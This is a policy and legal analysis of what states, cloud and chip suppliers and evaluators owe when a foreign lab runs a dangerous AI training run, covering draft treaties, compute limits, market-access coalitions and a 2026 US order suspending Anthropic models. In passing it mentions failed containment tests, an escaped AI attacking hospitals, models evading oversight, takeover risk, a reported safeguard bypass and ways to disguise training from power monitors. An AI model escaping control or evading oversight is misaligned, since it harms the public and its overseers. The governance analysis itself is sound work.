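Under existing law, a host government can dispute nearly every step of a complaint about a dangerous training run, from whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI to whether foreign states have the right to complain. Supporters of a treaty want states to settle these points before an emergency.

Suppose the host state in the four-state example belonged to a treaty that capped the computing used in any training run and required members to report large runs in advance. The host would break the treaty as soon as a large run began unreported, so the other members would not have to wait for a disaster or prove that one was likely. The treaty could also name a court to hear disputes and give every member the right to bring a complaint.

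A treaty has drawbacks too. Negotiations can take years, and governments tend to accept only limits that their companies will tolerate. A run just below the limit would comply with the treaty even if its containment tests had gone badly. The talks might also weaken claims under existing law, because a host government could argue that nobody would negotiate a new duty if one already existed. Negotiators could reduce that risk with a clause that preserves any customary duties.

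### Why a treaty does not bind states that stay out

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the treaty's members intended to create one and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing.

The United States has never ratified the convention, but the principle predates it. The International Court of Justice's predecessor applied the principle in 1932, after France claimed that the Treaty of Versailles had ended Switzerland's customs-free zones on French soil near Geneva. The court held that the treaty bound Switzerland, which had not signed it, only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

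If a hundred countries banned training runs above a certain size and the United States did not join, an American run above that size would not violate the ban. The members' rule might eventually become customary law, as Article 38 recognises, but that would require wide acceptance, and a state that had objected from the start could claim an exemption.

Treaty designers therefore try to put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Members can agree to withhold chips or market access from non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals. This puts no obligation on non-members, because members are only deciding what they themselves will trade. But a new treaty cannot cancel promises that members have already made to a non-member, such as those under World Trade Organization rules.

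### Limits and inspections in the draft treaties

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

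Their draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Members would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation, but only about a week to reach the amount at which inspectors become involved.

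These limits would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, too few to require reporting. The draft therefore also restricts research and allows a technical body to change the limits. Supplier states' control over chips will also matter less if developers need fewer of them.

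The coalition's executive council would begin with the two leading host states, the United States and China, each with a veto. They could invite others with particular influence over AI development, so the machinery state might get a seat, but the small state probably would not.

An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives smaller countries more power. It was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and would create an international agency in which each member has one vote. A council of 15, including ten elected members, could order an inspection by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. This is fairer to the states that share the danger, but it gives those two countries less reason to join. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law.

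### What members would owe with respect to non-members

Article I is almost identical in both drafts. Each member must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other members to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member states. The word "or" means that a member can comply by not interfering. So even people who believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone have not drafted a general duty to act against projects abroad.

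Scher and colleagues still consider their Article I stronger than the corresponding promise by nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help others obtain nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined that treaty, built nuclear weapons.

The book's draft is similarly cautious about gathering information. Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member states but says they have no obligation to do so. A small state that learned of failed containment tests in a non-member state could keep them to itself without breaking this article.

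The strict duties concern trade. Article VI of the book's draft would forbid members from selling AI chips or the machines that make them without the agency's approval, and the agency would normally refuse sales to non-members. Even advanced chips not meant for AI would need approval before going to a non-member. The state that exports chipmaking machines would therefore have a firm legal duty to stop its exports, whereas today it can mostly choose whether to do so.

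Article XII goes further and lets members use sabotage or military force against a non-member as a last resort. The members could waive their own objections to such attacks, but not a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties.

The book's draft treaty is also designed to prevent a country from joining to obtain chips and then leaving. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the treaty would still bind it, and it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

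Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China, which claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

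### A framework convention and a treaty for middle powers

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, suggests a gentler design. States would first agree on general aims and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. A core group could adopt the protocol on safety before others joined.

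Under that protocol, no state could allow an AI system in its "sphere of effective control" that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorised it. Systems with a manageable risk would need a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next risk category up. The most dangerous systems would be banned until adequate safeguards existed.

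Such a treaty would give the duty to prevent harm a clear legal basis, at least for the states that joined. It would do less to oblige outside states to act, because each member's main duties concern what it controls. The phrase "effective control" might cover a data centre that a supplier state's company runs abroad, but negotiators would have to make that explicit.

All these designs eventually depend on the main host states. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues try to avoid that with an agreement that countries other than the superpowers could start themselves. The members would inspect one another, restrict trade with countries that stayed out, control exports of AI inputs and agree in advance how to respond if anyone pursued superintelligence. As more countries joined, the trade restrictions would become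 more costly for those outside, including the superpowers.

This design places the heaviest demands on bystander states, and it would expose them to retaliation before the coalition was large enough to protect them. It would also need the main supplier states from the beginning, because an agreement without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan could do little to limit the supply of chips.

An American signature looks unlikely for now. Ratification would require the president's cooperation and the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, but President Donald Trump opposes any binding regulation of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and propose to build up to it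 in stages.

### Making market access depend on safety

Countries that buy AI services could form a coalition without the agreement of the country where the developers are based. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on agreed safety requirements. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarised their article for Project Syndicate, developers would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The governments would share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union as possible participants.

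The European Union already does something similar on its own. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and can order it to withdraw a model.

The pressure a larger coalition could apply depends on how much developers earn outside the United States and China. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported in September 2025 that 21.6% of its chatbot's use was in the United States. The company does not offer Claude in China, so nearly four-fifths of use came from outside both countries. Revenue is probably more concentrated in the United States, since American businesses buy a great deal of AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 51% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States,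 but most of that came from advertising.

If spending on AI follows economic output, a developer that earns half its revenue outside the United States and China would get about a quarter of its revenue from the economies that LaForge and Orr named. Those economies produced about $32 trillion in 2024, roughly half of the world's output outside the United States and China. Without India and Japan, their share of the developer's revenue would be about a fifth. Either estimate could be far off, because richer countries probably spend a larger part of their income on AI.

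A quarter of a developer's revenue is probably far more than independent tests would cost, so a threat to close these markets could plausibly get developers to accept testing and audits. The threat is much less likely to stop a training run, because a company that expects its next model to transform the whole economy might accept losing some customers for a few years.

The condition would also come too late if it applied only to products, because the danger can arise before the laboratory sells anything. The coalition would therefore have to judge all of the company's conduct and refuse even its older products if it ran dangerous projects at home. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on both development and deployment can be verified and independently audited. The market state would still need to check whether its trade agreements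 allowed it to exclude a product because of the company's conduct elsewhere.

The coalition would have less influence over developers that give their models away, as several Chinese companies do. A government could ban commercial use of such a model, but the developer would lose little revenue because users can download the model and run it on their own machines.

Making tests a condition of market access could still strengthen the position of government testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before release, has no legal power to make companies hand them over and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). If companies had to accept the tests to sell in a large market, any that refused would lose customers there.

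### When the host cuts off access first

Outside states also depend on the host, as the United States showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

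SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models following abrupt* (2026) reported that citizens of allied countries were not exempt. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found one, and the company's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. The order's legal basis was uncertain, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. An Anthropic customer challenged it in court on 23 June.

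The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected American organisations, and Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

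A coalition that threatened to exclude American developers would have to prepare for a similar order in retaliation. A hospital that relied on a blocked model could lose it within hours, while the developer's revenue would fall over weeks or months. The coalition's threat is more credible if its members can switch to other models, so a government that wants to use its market power should arrange alternatives first.

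The host would also be harmed. The June order interrupted American customers' work, and a longer one would give foreign customers a reason to choose other suppliers. The order also makes it harder for the United States to argue that it lacks the means to control its laboratories, since the order took a new model off the market worldwide in one evening. Stopping a training run would require a different order, though, because this one concerned foreigners' access.

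Supplier states have bargaining power. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. Because the United States might abandon the deal once it no longer needed its allies, Forethought suggests that they demand a means of disabling American data centres. No American government is likely to accept that demand. The deal also would not improve safety unless the suppliers asked for tests as well as access.

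Other analysts want middle powers to aim lower. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 that none of them could match the United States or China in every part of AI, and that their joint efforts should stay modest and preserve their options and bargaining power. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges safety advocates to appeal to these countries' national interests instead of promoting global governance. After June 2026 the two aims overlap more than he suggests, because a country with alternative suppliers is less dependent and better able to insist on safety.

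### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The closest thing to a coalition in 2026 was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. It asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

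The call had 22 signatories at its launch and more than 30 by late October. They included the leader of the Netherlands, an important supplier state. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Without India and Japan, the signatories had much less market power than LaForge and Orr's coalition would need.

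The statement creates no legal duty and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Britain's absence did not mean it opposed international rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

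The United States has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House declaring that "we believe each company should" adopt certain controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts this "should" with the "will" or "shall" of an enforceable agreement. Even if the accord were binding, an outside state could not rely on it, because the companies promised nothing to foreign governments.

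The UN has created two bodies on AI, but neither can impose rules. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence about risks but does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. By September it had published its first thematic brief. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited outside experts, including staff of frontier laboratories, to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

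The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A small state could use it to raise concerns about a dangerous training run, but the Dialogue has no power to order an inspection or a delay.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged states to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons or building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Governments had announced no such agreement by late November 2026. LaForge and Orr now want middle powers to pursue red lines at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

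## The view that outsiders owe no such duty

Dozens of governments have signed statements on AI safety, but none has accepted an obligation to police research in another country. Sceptics think they are right to refuse, but some of the sceptics' objections rule out more than others. An objection about consent, if sound, rules out any new legal duty, while an objection about cost might rule out an embargo but still leave a duty to pass on a warning.

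### Consent and sovereignty

The legal objection goes back to the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the ICJ's predecessor. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, but the court disagreed, on its president's casting vote. It reasoned that states are bound by rules they have accepted, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

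On this reasoning, the small state in the example doesn't need permission to stay silent. Anyone who says the state must act has to find a rule it has accepted, in a treaty or through custom. The ICJ applied similar reasoning to weapons in 1986, when it said no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. If a government may build as many missiles as it likes, a sceptic can fairly ask why its neighbours should have to stop one of its companies from training a model.

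The host state could also object that the customary ban on intervention, which protects each state's choice of political and economic system from coercion, covers how it regulates its software industry. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and Beijing would probably describe an embargo by the machinery state in those terms.

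The *Lotus* judgment supports this view less than it appears to, because courts do not require states to consent to every application of a rule. The ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn foreign ships about mines in peacetime, although Albania had never agreed to give such warnings. The treaty that required them applied only in war, so the court relied on general principles. In 2010 Bruno Simma, an ICJ judge, criticised his colleagues for still reasoning as the *Lotus* judges had.

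But Albania's duty concerned its own waters, so the case does not establish a rule that binds outsiders. The consent argument therefore succeeds against a general legal duty to police foreign laboratories. States keep their existing obligations, such as protecting their own residents' lives and not helping another state break the law. The argument does not defeat a moral duty either, since Singer's passer-by has to help the child without having agreed to anything. The *Lotus* reasoning also supports an outside state's freedom to cut off trade if it wants to act.

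### Acting on a disputed forecast

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Sceptics fear that a duty to act on AI would give governments a similar excuse to intervene, and that their claims would be even harder to check because the danger may lie in a system that nobody has trained yet.

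The Korea Times' editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues for restraint on the grounds that experts have reached no consensus on extinction, and that the recent incidents with rogue AI agents came mostly from poor oversight and engineering, which companies can fix with known security practices. Others find even a small chance intolerable. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that Beth Barnes, head of the AI-testing non-profit METR, said the world should not accept a 1% risk of an AI takeover to get the benefits sooner.

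The value of a preventive measure depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the machinery state $1 trillion, and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure is worth $10 million if the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, and $10 billion if it is one in ten. A $3 billion export ban would make sense only on the higher estimate. A small team that read foreign test results and warned other governments, at a cost of $5 million, would be worth paying for on both.

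Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, though it does justify demanding stronger evidence for more intrusive measures. The editorial itself recommends that Congress require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and that the American government share more information with allies, which is consistent with this approach. The objection is also weaker when the evidence is a failed containment test, because the failure has already happened and other experts can examine it.

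### Safety as a pretext

A company that asks for safety rules may also hope they will hurt its competitors. Alex Krasodomski, director of the digital society programme at Chatham House, discussed this suspicion in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in AI development. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) took the warning seriously but did not want it to become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

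The comment cited David Sacks, a former White House official responsible for AI, according to a summary by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Krasodomski was suspicious of any proposal that would hinder competition, such as a ban on open-source models or weaker product liability. He also thought competition could slow development, because it reduces the commercial reward for spending enormous sums on training.

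Some evidence supports the charge about rivalry. In his essay, Amodei asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic has also argued that Chinese laboratories cannot keep up because they lack computing power, and Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict powerful Chinese models in the United States. If an American official asked the machinery state to cut off a careless Chinese laboratory, that state could not be sure the official would make the same request about a careless American one.

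A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it. People who oppose regulation have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the fear of losing to China to head off oversight, citing Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an example.

Trade law already contains a test for pretext. A state that relies on the WTO exception for protecting human life must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation, or use the measure as a disguised restriction on trade. The machinery state would probably fail this test if it punished a Chinese laboratory for bad containment results but kept supplying an American laboratory whose results were the same. It would have a better defence if it published its conditions in advance and applied them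 to every customer.

### What poorer states would give up

Most countries had no part in creating the danger, and many still want the technology. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace Foundation, 2026) cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject binding rules if the countries that already have frontier AI seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The Chinese foreign ministry appeals to the same feeling. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

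Coercive measures could hurt poorer states most. A country that joined a boycott might lose the only medical or translation software it can afford. Attacks on data centres could do more harm than a boycott. Stauffacher describes how strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no role in the conflict.

He proposes a narrow set of binding rules combined with better access to AI. The rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to systems that were well beyond the previous state of the art and whose training passed a threshold set somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Even the lower figure is a hundred times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so a country that adapted an existing model to its own language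 would be unlikely to reach it. In return, richer countries would support shared regional computing centres, fund open models as public goods and help other countries adapt them.

Stauffacher compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised members peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restrictions. Many people in the Global South think the promise was poorly kept, so he wants the access to be funded and to come early. But his rules would also apply to open models, so they could prevent anyone from freely releasing models above the threshold, which may be the ones poorer states want most.

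The fairness argument limits a duty to act but doesn't refute it. It is a good reason to make rich states pay more and to excuse poor ones from imposing costly sanctions. It gives a poor state little reason to withhold test results, because sharing them takes few resources and the state's own people are in danger too.

### Whether a duty would make states look away

Under the genocide model, the duty begins when a government learns of a serious risk, so a government that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to find out. American officials had a similar concern during the Rwandan genocide, when a Defense Department discussion paper of 1 May 1994 urged caution about using the word "genocide" because such a finding could commit the government to "actually 'do something'".

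In the example, the machinery state might tell its export office not to ask for containment tests, and its intelligence service might refuse information from an ally. The ICJ's wording limits what a state can gain by staying ignorant, because the duty also covers a state that *should* normally have learned of the risk. But it would be hard to prove that a state should have learned of an AI risk, since outsiders can learn so little about systems that a laboratory uses only internally.

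Making the first duty small would help. A government has little reason to avoid hearing a credible warning if it only has to pass the warning on, but a strong reason if it has to impose an embargo. Governments may also want the information. According to The Irish Times, the European Commission hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators notice signs that AI models were evading human oversight. This is weak evidence against the objection, though, because the Commission had no duty to stop foreign projects when it hired the specialists.

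Sceptics also worry that the host state would relax if other states had to act as well. Under the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case, a host could not reduce what it owed by blaming a neighbour that had kept quiet. The ICJ awarded Britain the full amount of its claim in that case, even though Albania had not laid the mines itself. The worry is more plausible politically, because a host that expected its allies to strengthen their power grids and hospital networks at their own expense would face less pressure to slow its laboratories.

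### Washington, Beijing and the futility objection

A duty that depends on influence is strongest for the states with the most influence. For frontier AI, these include the United States and China, each of which is an outsider to the other's laboratories. Both also want their own laboratories to continue.

President Donald Trump set out the American position on 29 September 2026 at the launch of a government chatbot. He promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI and said that "we're leading by a lot", according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also refused to support calls for guardrails. Two weeks earlier he had said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’* reported that later on 29 September he described the companies' voluntary accord as "morally binding".

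China's government speaks more readily about international rules, but it has not offered to slow down either. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun's reply to the American executives who had called for a slowdown. He said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and called for "open and inclusive development". In July President Xi Jinping had given a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of AI governance, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

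The US and China nevertheless held a dialogue on AI in September, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Before the two countries' leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

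At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that the United States will still restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Both governments will discuss risks and warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit its own AI development.

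Some commentators in outside states doubt that their countries can achieve much alone. Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, wrote in Singapore's Straits Times that any effective guard rails will have to come from the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski thinks that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to lead on AI safety, but concedes that it needs the support of both powers.

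Supplier states seem to be the exception, but their power is also limited. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that the company makes in California, so an American government that wanted its laboratories to keep growing could retaliate against a Dutch embargo by blocking those parts. The Netherlands has much more freedom to restrict sales to China, which American policy also supports.

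The ICJ refused to excuse Serbia because its efforts would have failed, but that reasoning applies only where a duty already exists. Futility carries more weight as a moral objection, because a government should not sacrifice its citizens' income for a gesture. To rely on that objection, however, the government must be sure that the effort would fail even if other states joined in. Political conditions can also change. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommend preparing for one. A supplier state that could not stop a training run today might still draft the conditions it would demand after a serious accident.

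### Duties small enough to survive

These objections apply least to sharing information, which does not coerce the host, does little harm if the forecast turns out to be wrong, and is possible even for a poor state. The remaining problem is secrecy, because if the small state learned about the failed tests from a spy, publishing them could expose the source. It could instead tell the other two states privately without sharing the documents, but they would then have less reason to believe it.

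A duty not to assist is compatible with the host's sovereignty, because a state that refuses to sell machines leaves the host free to carry on without them. Of these smaller duties, only this one has a firm basis in current law, in the narrow form of Article 16. A wider version, covering sales to private laboratories, would cost supplier states much more and would be easier to abuse. It should therefore depend on specific evidence, such as a failed test, and apply to laboratories in every country.

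A state that joins negotiations consents to less than it seems to, since it would be bound only by terms it later accepted. But a host government could attend every meeting for years while its laboratories carried on with their work. Outside states would do better to ask for something specific at the start, such as seeing the results of containment tests before a large run begins. If the host refused, the state that supplies the machinery and the state that provides the market would at least know that talks were unlikely to be enough.

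## Companies, evaluators and employees as third parties

Cloud providers and outside evaluators work much more closely with an AI laboratory than foreign governments do, and investors may too, so one of them will usually hear about a failed containment test first. The laboratory's employees know even more, though most of them have no say in whether a training run goes ahead. International law places almost no direct duties on these people and firms, so their duties depend mainly on national law and their contracts.

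### When the law makes a stranger help

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an adult who lets a stranger's child drown in Singer's pond usually breaks no law. The main exceptions are for people already connected with the danger. A parent must try to rescue their child, and someone who carelessly knocks a person into the water must try to help. Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* explains that a duty to control another person's conduct, or to warn of it, has traditionally required a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim.

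Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969 after telling his therapist at the University of California that he planned to. Therapists there told the campus police, who briefly detained him, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, according to the casebook edition of *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California* (1976). The Supreme Court of California held that the therapists could be liable for failing to take reasonable care to protect her, and that a patient's confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to others. The police owed her no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

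In his separate opinion, Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held them liable for a danger they merely *should* have predicted. A company that had read the results of the laboratory's failed tests would meet even his stricter standard, provided it also had a special relationship.

The harder problem is that nobody can name the victims. In 1980, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court considered a youth who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if the county released him, and who did so within a day of his release. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A duty to warn about a training run that endangers almost everyone would be hard to establish for the same reason.

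Many civil-law countries punish people who fail to help someone in danger. Under Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, anyone who deliberately fails to assist a person in peril, when they could do so without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison. The German offence carries up to one year in prison and also covers a common danger to the public. These laws suit emergencies that someone can see happening. They would probably not apply before a training run starts, but they might apply to an engineer in Paris who chose not to disconnect an escaped AI system that was attacking hospitals, when they could have done so safely.

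### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. They should also try to prevent harm directly linked to their products or services through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it.

What the company should do depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change its business partner's behaviour. It should use the leverage it has and try to gain more if it has too little, for instance by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving might cause. Leverage alone does not create the responsibility. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, did not want to blame companies for every abuse they might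 have been able to stop.

A cloud provider whose machines ran the dangerous training would probably count as directly linked to any resulting harm. If it kept running the training after learning about the failed tests, critics could argue that it was contributing to that harm.

The Guiding Principles are not binding. As Just Security notes, companies' human rights commitments remain voluntary, so nobody can enforce them internationally. Some countries have turned parts of the Principles into law, but those laws may not cover a company's relationships with its customers. France's 2017 law on corporate vigilance requires very large French companies to watch for serious abuses by their subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers. A laboratory that rents computers is the provider's customer, so it would fall outside that list.

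### Cloud and chip suppliers

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require similar checks from companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Providers would verify a customer's identity and owners, ask what the computing was for and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would be roughly the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023, so the scheme would affect only a few customers.

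Providers already have much of the information they would need, because they bill by the hour for each chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit that multiplies each chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the number of active seconds and the number of chips to estimate total operations. For example, 50,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the lower end of the threshold range Stauffacher suggested.

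Billing records don't show what a customer is computing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the chips are networked, since training and everyday use of a model tend to need different network setups. Power draw may also help tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on models their detector had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as everyday use, and an improved detector still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them.

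These results are encouraging, but a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once, and recognising it as training doesn't show that it is dangerous. A provider also cannot see work done on a developer's own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer can split its work between several providers or countries. Egan and Heim expect such evasion because bank customers split payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Providers could compare records to catch this, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

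A supplier such as a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but it may not know enough to avoid doing so by mistake. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway, a company that hosts software for over three million users. Google restored the account about nine minutes after the problems began, but the outage lasted about eight hours, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*.

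Chip makers can also influence who uses their chips after a sale. Nvidia reportedly told some cloud partners to lease its chips only to customers it had approved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* says that some partners objected and that the attempt raised antitrust concerns inside the company. A chip maker that vetted customers for safety could raise the same concerns, especially if it had invested in those customers' competitors.

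American law on suppliers has mostly concerned their customers' nationality. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report large training runs by foreigners if the models could help with malicious cyber activity. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted.

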